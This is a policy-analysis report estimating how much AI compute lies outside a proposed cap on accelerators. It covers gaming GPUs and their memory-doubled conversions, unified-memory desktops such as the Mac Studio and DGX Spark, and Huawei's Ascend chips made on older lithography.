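The RTX 6000 Ada has the same processor as the RTX 4090 but is 2.2 times as fast at 16-bit training arithmetic. It has 11% more active circuits, but most of the difference comes from a limit on gaming cards. According to Nvidia's specifications, they run at half speed when they add up results at the 32-bit precision usual in training. With less accurate 16-bit totals, the 4090 reaches 330 TFLOP/s and the 5090 reaches 419. The newer professional cards run at full speed with either precision, so Nvidia chose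 to halve the speed of its gaming cards.

This choice affects how a regulator would count the cards. An RTX 5090 is 0.21 H100e under the convention used so far, but 0.42 H100e under the TPP formula if it uses the card's highest 8-bit speed. Calculated that way, the RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, above the October 2023 threshold of 4,800. Data Center Dynamics reported that the new rules banned the card's sale to China.

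Even at full speed, a 5090 does less than half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, although its die is nearly as large (750 square millimetres against 814). Much of the 5090's die handles graphics, and no licence or setting can change that.

Manufacturers can largely choose how much memory to put on a card. The RTX PRO 6000 has three times as much as the 5090 on the same processor. They have much less choice over memory bandwidth, which depends on the number of data connections between the processor and its memory and on the speed of each connection. The 5090 has 512 connections that each carry 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes per second, and the RTX PRO 6000 has the same bandwidth. HBM is faster because it sits inside the chip's package, where there is room for thousands of connections.

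The slow links are also fixed in the hardware. Neither professional card lists a connection faster than standard PCIe, so paying more for the same processor doesn't buy faster links.

Error correction detects and repairs bits that flip accidentally in memory. Nvidia advertises it on the professional RTX PRO 5000 but does not mention it in the specifications for the RTX 5090, which uses the same GDDR7 memory. A flipped bit might spoil one answer from a chatbot, but during training it can damage the model unnoticed, and the risk grows with the number of cards.

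At 16 bits, the 5090 draws about 2.7 watts per TFLOP/s, compared with 0.7 for the H100. But a 300-watt version of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 reaches 439 TFLOP/s, which makes it as efficient as the H100. The gaming card's poor efficiency therefore comes mainly from its halved arithmetic speed and from high clock speeds, which suit games.

### The driver licence

A graphics card needs a driver, the software a computer uses to control it. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers forbids "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, and forbids customers from using the software to provide commercial hosting services. Nvidia added the data-centre clause around the start of 2018, according to The Register (2018), which did not find it in a copy of the licence from 31 December 2017.

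Nvidia said it had not designed these cards for data centres. Data Center Dynamics reported that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers pay for similar but more expensive products. Both explanations may be true. Gaming cards are bulky and have open fans, which makes them awkward to pack into servers.

The clause is a weak barrier to substitution. The licence states that it does not cover the sale of the card, so anyone can legally buy a thousand of them. It also doesn't define a data centre, so it is unclear whether a converted office or warehouse counts as one. A large American or European company would probably obey the clause, because Nvidia could sue and the company would still want to buy Nvidia's other products. Smaller companies in other countries have less to fear from breaking it.

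Nvidia could also drop the clause at any time. If the clause is meant to protect accelerator sales, a cap would give Nvidia less reason to keep it, because the company would sell its full allowance of accelerators anyway.

### Twice the memory on the same processor

Chinese workshops sell RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. They move the processor to a different circuit board that has room for twice as many memory chips. The processor's arithmetic circuits and memory connections stay the same, so doubling the memory doesn't double its speed or bandwidth. Nvidia's own RTX 6000 Ada has the same processor and 48 gigabytes of memory, but its bandwidth is slightly lower than a 4090's.

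The extra memory lets the converted card hold a model with 72 billion parameters, whose weights take up 36 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The weights don't fit on a standard 4090 or a 5090, but they leave 12 gigabytes free on the converted card for users' conversations. The card has to read all 36 gigabytes for each token it generates, so one user gets at most 28 tokens per second. Reading a 4,000-token prompt still takes at least 3.5 seconds, because the extra memory doesn't reduce the arithmetic the processor has to do. Two standard 4090s could hold the model between them and would have twice the computing speed and memory bandwidth of the converted card, though they would lose some time exchanging results.

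The extra memory also allows larger batches. A standard 4090 running the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with 4-bit weights and 1 gigabyte per conversation, has room for 8 users and can produce about 340 tokens per second in total. The 48-gigabyte version has room for 32 users and can produce about 680, which matches the output of two standard cards at roughly half the power.

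The reported prices roughly match this expectation. Tom's Hardware put the price of a finished 48-gigabyte card in China at around $3,320, while two ordinary 4090s at the original list price of $1,599 cost about $3,200. The upgrade itself cost about $430, so the seller either made a good profit or paid well above list price for the original card.

*Tom's Hardware's Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads* describes an earlier offer from AutoDL, a Chinese company that rents out servers for AI work. AutoDL listed 48-gigabyte versions of the 4090D, the slightly slower model for China, which reportedly sold for around $2,500, or $685 more than the ordinary card. It also listed a 32-gigabyte RTX 4080 Super for 3 cents an hour. That can't be a normal market rent, since electricity alone for a 320-watt card costs about that much at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

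Other workshops rebuild cards without adding memory. Data Center Dynamics reported that, after the October 2023 rule, Chinese factories began putting the processors and memory of RTX 4090s on new boards for servers. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* describes a video of a largely automated workshop doing this with 5090s. The rebuilt cards have coolers that let them run continuously for longer, which makes them easier to use in a data centre, but they have the same arithmetic performance, memory and links as any other 5090.

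Nobody has published a reliable count of either kind of conversion. Khan guesses that the workshop in the video has "probably" converted thousands of cards. Even 100,000 converted 5090s would amount to about 21,000 H100e, less than 0.1% of the accelerators in operation.

These conversions also reflect the export controls. A buyer outside China who wants a GB202 processor with plenty of memory can order an RTX PRO 6000. Under a global cap that counted professional cards but not gaming ones, buyers everywhere would have a reason to buy conversions, and the trade could grow well beyond Chinese demand so far.

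### How many gaming cards there are

Estimating the computing capacity of the world's gaming cards requires knowing how many of each model are in use and how fast each model is.

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted 11.2 million desktop graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and 44.8 million in all of 2025 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). The firm's figures add up to about 115 million cards from the start of 2024 to September 2026, if shipments in the last quarter of 2024 were similar to those in the year's other quarters.

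The number in use is less certain, because nobody knows how long people keep their cards. The firm's forecasts of this number have varied a lot. In 2024 it expected 119 million cards in 2028, as TechPowerUp reported. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, expects 193 million in 2030. The calculations below assume 150 million today, with a range of 120 to 190 million.

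The best public source on the mix of models is the monthly survey of users' computers by Steam, the online games shop. The survey is voluntary, and its results fluctuate. According to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), the share of PCs with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory fell by more than nine percentage points in November 2026, and the share with 24 gigabytes fell from 5.4% to 2.3%. A change in who answered the survey is a likelier explanation than the one IT之家 gives, the spread of new mainstream cards, because millions of people did not get rid of their larger cards within a month.

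The table applies the November shares to 150 million cards.

| Graphics memory | Share in November 2026 | Share in October 2026 | Cards | Assumed 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 26.9% | 53 million | 40 | 2.1 million H100e |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | 12.9% | 31 million | 50 | 1.6 million |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | 26.4% | 26 million | 80 | 2.1 million |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 5.4% | 3.5 million | 130 | 0.5 million |
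| 32 GB | 0.5% (assumed) | 0.5% (assumed) | 0.8 million | 210 | 0.2 million |

The assumed speeds are based on typical Nvidia cards in each group, such as the RTX 3070 for 8 gigabytes, and reduced where many owners have slower models. In the 12-gigabyte group, for example, an RTX 5070 reaches 62 TFLOP/s, but the older and slower 3060 is almost as common. The 32-gigabyte share is a guess for the RTX 5090. The 4090 once reached 0.96%, according to Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU*, and the 5090 had a higher launch price. The remaining PCs, about a quarter, count as zero because most have too little memory or no separate graphics card.

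The total is about 6.4 million H100e, or about 7 million with the October shares. That is roughly a fifth of the estimated 33 million H100e of accelerators in operation. Steam's survey biases the total downward by including laptops, which tend to have less graphics memory than desktops, and upward because its users care more about graphics than the average owner of a desktop card. Keeping running totals at 16 bits would double the figure for Nvidia's cards but would hardly speed up decoding.

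### How much of that capacity AI companies could use

Companies will never use most of these cards for AI work. Applying three reductions to the total gives a rough estimate of usable capacity.

The low case first excludes cards with less than 24 gigabytes of memory. Cards with 8 or 12 gigabytes can run only small models, and AI companies have little need to find extra capacity for those. Even 16 gigabytes is barely enough for the 4-bit version of the 32-billion-parameter model, leaving almost no memory for conversations.

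Some people who bought their cards to play games would sell them if prices rose far enough, and others would rent them out overnight. No survey shows how many would do either, so the table uses assumed shares of 5%, 10% and 30%.

Finally, gaming cards in people's homes should count for less because they have slow connections and are unavailable when their owners want to play. A company that buys the cards and puts them in a building can run small models on them all day.

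| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards in use | 120 million | 150 million | 190 million |
| Steam survey month | November | November | October |
| Least memory counted | 24 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Capacity of those cards | 0.5 million H100e | 2.7 million | 5.6 million |
| Share that moves to AI work | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Share usable after connections and interruptions | 50% | 75% | 100% |
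| Usable capacity | 12,000 H100e | 200,000 H100e | 1.7 million H100e |

The range is very wide, mainly because nobody knows how many owners would part with their cards. The middle case is equivalent to about 0.6% of the accelerators in operation, and the high case to about 5%. All three cases are estimates of capacity for inference and small experiments. Almost none of that capacity is usable for frontier pretraining because of the slow links described earlier.

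Peak arithmetic speed understates what the cards could do in decoding. If the 16-gigabyte cards average 700 gigabytes per second, the middle case has as much memory bandwidth as about 500,000 H100s. It would also take about 3 million cards, which would draw nearly a gigawatt at full load, around five times as much power as H100s with the same total arithmetic speed.

The best cards would run out quickly. In the earlier example, a company needed about 290,000 RTX 5090s to replace B300s for half of its inference. If about 750,000 of these cards are in use, as assumed here, the company would have to buy nearly 40% of them.

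AI buyers may already be competing with consumers for the fastest cards. Peddie reported that high-end sales rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026 even as prices went up, and suggested that consumers were hurrying to buy before prices rose further. The figures don't track how the cards are used, so some could have been bought for AI work.

### Folding@home and Ethereum mining

Volunteers have already pooled very large numbers of home computers through Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. It reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI. That was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, but it equals the peak speed of only about 2,500 H100s. Folding@home relies mainly on 32-bit arithmetic, which an RTX 5090 does at half its 16-bit speed, so 5,000 H100s may be a fairer comparison.

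Gaming cards have become much faster since that peak in 2020. The RTX 5090 is about three times as fast at 32-bit arithmetic as the RTX 3090, the top gaming card of that year. If the same volunteers returned with cards three times as fast, they would supply 7,500 to 15,000 H100e, which is close to the low estimate. They donated their computing power in 2020 during a pandemic, to a cause many of them cared about.

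Cryptocurrency mining shows how many graphics cards people will put to work when it is profitable. Until September 2022, the Ethereum network rewarded people for solving puzzles that ran well on these cards. Nobody counted the cards, but the network's speed allows a rough estimate. In mid-2022, the network made around 900 trillion attempts at these puzzles per second, equivalent to about 15 million RTX 3070s making about 60 million each. Specialised mining machines did part of the work, which suggests 10 to 15 million graphics cards.

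If each card is counted as an RTX 3070, those cards come to 400,000 to 600,000 H100e, two to three times the middle estimate. Their combined memory bandwidth equaled that of 1.3 to 2 million H100s. Bandwidth limited Ethereum mining, as it usually limits decoding, so miners had already assembled a large pool of hardware roughly suited to decoding.

Mining was easier than AI inference in several ways. An 8-gigabyte card had enough memory, and miners had no customers who expected quick answers or data privacy. If a card went offline for an hour, its owner lost an hour's income, but no one else was affected. Many miners also bought new cards for mining, so the size of the mining fleet is not a measure of how many gamers gave up theirs. Nvidia's driver licence also permitted mining in data centres, under an exception for blockchain processing.

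The high estimate would need about 18 million cards, which still seems less far-fetched given the 10 to 15 million used for mining. If running models on gaming cards became as profitable as mining was, the middle estimate would probably be too low. The main reason for doubt is that most of the cards that once mined Ethereum would have too little memory for the models that companies most want to move.

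## Apple silicon and other computers with unified memory

Some desktop computers have plenty of memory but slow arithmetic, the reverse of a gaming card. They use unified memory, a single pool shared by the ordinary processor cores and the graphics cores. In a PC with a separate graphics card, a model too large for the card's own memory spills over into the PC's main memory. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis* explains that the card then has to fetch part of the model over a much slower connection, which slows it drastically. In a computer with 256 gigabytes of unified memory, the graphics cores can use most of that memory for one model. Eight RTX 5090s together have 256 gigabytes.

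### Machines on sale in late 2026

The main choices are Apple's Mac Studio, Nvidia's DGX Spark and small PCs built around AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, including AMD's own Ryzen AI Halo. Most of Apple's computers have too little memory to belong in this group. The M6 chip in the new Mac mini, for example, supports at most 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Apple (2026).

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Price | Price per GB of memory | Bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
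|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 | $5,899 | $46 | 104 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96 GB | 1,200 | $6,799 | $71 | 176 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 | $11,299 | $44 | 106 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 | $22,299 | $44 | 54 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 | $6,995 | $55 | 39 |
| Mini PC, Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 | $3,650 | $29 | 70 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo, Max+ Pro 495 | 192 GB | about 256 | $7,299 | $38 | 35 |
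| Nvidia B300, with its share of a server | 288 GB | 8,000 | $55,200 | $192 | 145 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, with its share of a server | 32 GB | 1,790 | $2,760 | $86 | 649 |

The Mac prices come from Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* and TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) gives the prices of the Spark and the mini PC, and *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* (Lilly, 2026) gives the price of the larger AMD machine. AMD's bandwidth is calculated from the width and speed of the memory connection. The graphics cores in the 192-gigabyte machine can use 160 gigabytes of its memory.

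Any of these computers costs far less per gigabyte of memory than a B300. However, memory bandwidth usually limits decoding, and only the 96-gigabyte M5 Ultra offers more bandwidth per dollar than a B300. The RTX 5090 at its launch price offers several times as much per dollar as any of these computers. Unified memory is therefore most useful for a model that is too large for a gaming card but has few active weights, which are the ones the computer must read for each token.

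Arithmetic speeds are harder to compare. AMD's first Ryzen AI Halo reaches 60 TFLOP/s on a 120-watt power budget, according to *AMD Announces AI Halo Workstation, Confirms Gorgon Halo Details*. Nvidia advertises up to 1,000 TFLOP/s for the DGX Spark, but at 4 bits. The RTX 5090's advertised 4-bit speed is 16 times its 16-bit training speed. At that ratio, the Spark would train at about 63 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or 125 if Nvidia has not halved its training speed as it does on gaming cards. Either figure is a small fraction of an H100's 989 TFLOP/s. Apple (2026) compares its chips only with older ones, and claims that the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the peak AI speed of the M3 Ultra.

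### Quick to write, slow to read

Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compared a 128-gigabyte M5 Max laptop with Nvidia's 96-gigabyte RTX PRO 6000 card. Both ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a freely downloadable model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of which are active for each token. The model fits on the card only if each weight takes up at most about 6 bits, and 4 bits is the usual choice.

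| Prompt length (tokens) | Time to read the prompt, M5 Max | Time to read the prompt, RTX PRO 6000 | Tokens written per second, M5 Max | Tokens written per second, RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4.6 s | 1.3 s | 65.9 | 98.4 |
| 16,000 | 13.2 s | 5.8 s | 60.6 | 93.7 |
| 32,000 | 30.7 s | 12.7 s | 54.9 | 91.3 |

The laptop generates text at least 60% as fast as the card, although it has only about a third of the card's memory bandwidth. Someone asking short questions would hardly notice the difference. But with a 32,000-token prompt, roughly the length of a long report, the laptop user waits half a minute for the first word.

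Other tests also show that bandwidth only roughly predicts writing speed. Apple's older M4 Max has twice the bandwidth of the chip in the DGX Spark, but Tom's Hardware found that it wrote only 27% to 82% more tokens per second. The Spark used less energy than the M4 Max on a job with a 32,000-token context, because it read the prompt much faster. AMD's machine and the Spark have similar bandwidth, and HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* found them "neck and neck" in writing.

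Slow reading matters more as people move from chatbots to agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and reread files and earlier results. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* replayed recorded agent sessions, in which most of the work is prompt processing, with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8. The M5 Ultra finished in just under half the time of a Dell computer nearly identical to the DGX Spark and used about 16% less energy, which implies that it drew around 1.7 times as much power while it ran.

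Software can affect speed as much as hardware. When the testers switched to a better serving program, the same Mac generated text three times as fast with GLM 5.3 Flash, a larger model stored at 4 bits. Developers write such programs for Nvidia's data-centre chips first, so buyers of other machines may have to wait for them.

### Several users at once

Batching helps these computers less than it helps a data-centre chip. The computer can read the weights once for the whole batch, but it still has to process each user's prompt. If ten people each send the M5 Max a different 16,000-token prompt at the same moment, the last person waits over two minutes for an answer to begin. A B300 at 40% of its peak speed would process all ten prompts in under four seconds.

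Batching also helps less with models like this one, because different users' tokens usually need different weights. Even a small batch therefore makes the computer read more of the model in each round, and the saving is large only with many users.

The M5 Max takes about 13 seconds to process a 16,000-token prompt and 8 seconds to generate a 500-token answer, or 21 seconds in all. Even if batching eliminated the generation time, prompt processing would limit the computer to no more than about 270 such requests an hour. It could handle more in a long conversation, because it can reuse its stored results and process only the new text.

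### Linking several machines

Linking computers always adds memory, but whether it adds speed depends on how the software divides the model. If each machine holds some of the layers, the machines work one after another, and a single user gets tokens no faster than before. If every layer is split across the machines, they can all read their weights at once, but they have to exchange results many times for each token.

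Apple's machines exchange data over Thunderbolt 5 cables, which carry up to 120 gigabits (15 gigabytes) per second, compared with 1,800 gigabytes per second for a B300. *Thunderbolt 5 verbindet mehrere Mac Studios zu einem Super-Rechner* reports that communication was the bottleneck in earlier tests of four linked Macs. Apple has since let each Mac read another's memory directly, which cuts the delay. Apple now claims that four Mac Studios run a model up to three times as fast as one, so even in the manufacturer's best case, a quarter of their combined speed is lost.

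In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling linked four previous-generation Mac Studios to run very large models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Three current Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each could hold a 2-trillion-parameter model, the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, at 4 bits per parameter. They would cost about $67,000, while the four B300s needed for the same model would cost $221,000 with their servers. But if the Macs ran one at a time, they could generate at most 8 tokens per second for one user.

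The two largest models in the M5 Ultra test did not fit on a single DGX Spark. A linked pair of Sparks processed the longest prompts for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in under five minutes, while the Mac took 10 to 25 minutes. Tom's Hardware ran different serving programs on the two systems, so software explains part of the gap. The pair would cost at least 25% more than the Mac.

EXO Labs linked two machines, running prefill on a DGX Spark, which processes prompts quickly, and decode on an M3 Ultra Mac Studio, which generates text quickly. Willison reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that the combination was 2.8 times as fast on an 8,192-token prompt. But the model had only 8 billion parameters and would have fitted on one gaming card.

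### Cost per million tokens

The next table uses the same request, with a 16,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, to compare a Mac roughly with a data-centre server, spreading the cost of each machine over four years. It assumes that an M5 Max Mac Studio matches the laptop's speed, draws 150 watts, serves one user at a time and uses office space at no charge. The B300 processes prompts at 40% of its peak speed and generates answers for 100 users at once, each with an assumed 1 gigabyte of cache.

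| Machine | Share of the day in use | Cost per million tokens of answers |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 80% | $0.70 |
| B300 | 30% | $1.70 |
| M5 Max | 80% | $2.70 |
| M5 Max | 8% (about two hours) | $24 |

A Mac that is always busy costs about four times as much per token as an equally busy B300. The gap in the last row is much larger because the Mac is left idle some of the time. Most desktop computers are idle for most of the day, whereas a data centre can fill idle time by sharing each chip among customers.

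The B300's figures are calculations and may be too favorable. In Hardware Corner's test, the RTX PRO 6000 reached only about 11% of its peak speed while reading. If a B300 did no better, its cost at 80% use would rise to about $2, not far below the Mac's.

At 40%, replacing one B300 takes about 46 M5 Max machines, which together cost $271,000. The B300's price would have to rise from $40,000 to around $200,000 before Macs kept busy all day produced cheaper answers. Gaming cards become competitive at a much lower B300 price, for any model that fits on them.

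Individual buyers compare running a model locally with paying for a cloud service. AMD suggests that a local model could save someone $750 a month over paying for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Max 400*. This seller's estimate uses the retail price of the cloud service rather than the cost of running a server, and HotHardware notes that the local model performs noticeably differently.

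### Sales and the memory shortage

None of the three companies publishes sales of its high-memory machines. Delivery times suggest that Apple cannot meet demand, though long waits can also mean that it is making very few machines. MacRumors' *2025 vs. 2026 Mac Studio Buyer's Guide* reported a wait of 10 to 12 weeks for every M5 Ultra soon after its launch, and Tom's Hardware later found waits of 13 to 15 weeks.

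Memory has been the main constraint. In March 2025, a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option a year later and the 256-gigabyte one by May 2026. When the 512-gigabyte option returned in the autumn, the cheapest version cost $22,299. TechRadar calculates that Apple's charge for each additional gigabyte has almost quadrupled. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 when it launched in October 2025. Its price rose to $4,699 in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*, and reached $6,995 in October 2026.

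A cap on AI chips might reverse this trend. The companies that make HBM also make the ordinary memory in these computers, so if a cap reduced demand for HBM, they could shift production back. The computers would then get cheaper just as leading accelerators became more expensive. This wouldn't happen if manufacturers used the freed HBM in chips designed to fall outside the cap.

Without sales figures, we can only illustrate the scale of the leak. Suppose a million such machines were in use, each with 128 gigabytes of memory, 500 gigabytes per second of bandwidth and 60 TFLOP/s of arithmetic speed. Together they would have as much memory as 1.6 million H100s, but only as much bandwidth as 150,000 and as much arithmetic speed as 60,000. Those 60,000 would be about 0.2% of the estimated number of accelerators in operation, and owners would use much of that capacity for a few hours a day at most.

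### Private use and frontier training

These computers affect who can run a capable model unobserved more than they affect how much AI work the world can do. Apple advertises "complete privacy", and a law firm or hospital might reasonably pay several times the data-centre price to keep its documents in the building. The same privacy would make it hard to monitor how the machines are used under an international agreement. MIRI's practical test for an AI chip, which is based on large HBM capacity, would probably miss them because they contain no HBM, although a limit on the total memory in a cluster could include them.

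These computers are far too slow for frontier training. The M5 Max did about 25 trillion useful operations per second while reading prompts. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 2.3 million machines 100 days, even if sending data between them took no time. An owner could still fine-tune a small model on one, or generate answers for someone else's reinforcement learning.

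## Huawei's Ascend chips made on older lithography

Huawei's Ascend chips are AI accelerators with fast links, unlike gaming cards and desktop computers, which are poor at training because they weren't designed for it. But the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to make them without the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in leading factories. Ascend chips would weaken a cap if it covered only chips made on the newest processes, or if China stayed outside the agreement. How much they weakened it would depend on how many chips SMIC and its memory suppliers could produce and what developers could do with them.

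### Several exposures for one layer

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. The wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC relies on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nanometres.

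In a single exposure, a DUV machine can print parallel lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres. The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre-class chip repeats about every 40. ("7 nanometres" is the name of a generation and doesn't match any dimension on the chip.) SMIC makes these finer lines with multipatterning, which forms one layer's pattern in several steps. In one version, the machine prints every other line, the factory etches those lines into the wafer and coats it again, and the machine prints the missing lines in between. Another version prints the lines once, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line and removes the original, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice gives four. Coarser layers still need only one exposure.

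TSMC used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography to make its first 7-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's A100. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis forecast (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), calls one older model of ASML's DUV machines "perfectly capable" of making this class of chip and says that China can still buy it.

Multipatterning is slow and wasteful. A layer that needs four exposures takes four times as much machine time as a layer that needs one, plus extra coating and etching. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres off, some wires end up too close together and may short-circuit. Each extra step can also ruin chips. If 30 extra steps each spoiled 1% of the chips (invented figures), together they would spoil about a quarter.

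Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect because they cover more of the wafer. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip with a 137-square-millimetre die and a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same formula gives 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die, the size in Huawei's 910C, and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die, the size in its successor, the 950. A standard wafer would then yield about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller, which is probably why Huawei shrank the die.

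SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense through 2030. SMIC's next process should be only 20% denser than N+3, and increasing density further with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography would take even more exposures per layer.

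Transistor density explains only part of the performance gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. Nvidia's B300 also has about twice as much silicon area for arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and it draws more power.

### The 910C, 950PR and 950DT

Huawei sold mostly 910Cs in 2025 and began moving to the 950 in 2026. The 950 comes in two versions with the same compute die but different memory.

| Chip | Compute dies | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Machine balance (operations per byte) |
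|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Two of about 665 mm² | 781 | 128 GB | 3.2 | 244 |
| Ascend 950PR | Two of about 400 mm² | 486 | 128 GB | 1.6 | 304 |
| Ascend 950DT | Two of about 400 mm² | 486 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 | 122 |

(The 910C's speed comes from dividing the advertised speed of a 384-chip system by 384. The 950PR's assumes that it runs as fast as the 950DT.)

At 16 bits, the 950 is slower than the chip it replaces, but it can also work with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, at about 1,000 and 2,000 TFLOP/s respectively.

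The two versions of the 950 follow the split between prefill and decode described earlier. Slow memory does little harm in prefill, where a 4,000-token prompt for the 32-billion-parameter example model takes either version at least half a second at 16 bits. In decode, with 4-bit weights, the 950PR can generate at most 103 tokens per second for one user, and the 950DT at most 258. Huawei therefore puts its scarce HBM in the 950DT, which it intends for decode and training, and uses more readily available memory in the 950PR.

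Sources disagree about what that easier memory is. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) described it as Huawei's own "low-cost HBM". Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, a test for AI chips based on HBM capacity, like the one in the notes to MIRI's draft, would miss half the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

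### Larger systems of weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips partly by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 910Cs across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's main system connects 72 chips in one rack. The Huawei system has about 1.7 times the peak 16-bit speed of a rack of B300s but uses more than five times as many chips. Each 910C can send about 400 gigabytes per second to the others, compared with 900 for an Nvidia chip.

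The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets that fill 1,000 square metres. Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin rack that Nvidia planned for 2026. But the SuperPoD needs about 114 times as many chips as that rack, which holds 72, and an Nvidia customer could match its computing power by buying seven racks. About 1,770 B300s would match the SuperPoD's 16-bit speed and draw around 3.4 megawatts, compared with nearly 13 megawatts for the SuperPoD's compute cabinets.

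Huawei's links are also less uniform in its 8,192-chip SuperPoD. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all of them do so at once. According to Epoch AI, Huawei achieved this with 384 chips but cannot with 8,192. Traffic between distant chips in the SuperPoD must cross shared links that may be congested, so developers need software that keeps the heaviest exchanges between nearby chips.

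Large systems particularly suit mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which each token uses only a few of many specialised parts, called experts. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips means that each chip stores and reads fewer of them, which reduces the demands on its memory, but the chips have to send more data to each other.

Customers are buying these systems. Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the 384-chip systems by September 2025, and City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports over 1,000 a year later. A thousand full systems would contain 384,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100e.

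### Foreign parts in the 910C

Past Ascend sales are a poor guide to what China's factories can produce, because Huawei also used dies made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says the order went through a shell company and cites a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean high-bandwidth memory.

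Those dies might have been enough for almost everything Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Those chips would require between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, or at most 2.8 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so some of these chips must have contained them, but the sales figures don't show that SMIC could have supplied all the dies.

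SMIC may well be able to make enough Ascend dies now. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the illustrative 50 good dies per wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 5,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of the 2026 capacity. Most of the rest goes to phone processors and other chips. Even at half that yield, SMIC could make the dies.

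HBM is the tighter limit. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Each 910C takes eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by asking how many chips each source of memory could supply.

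| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

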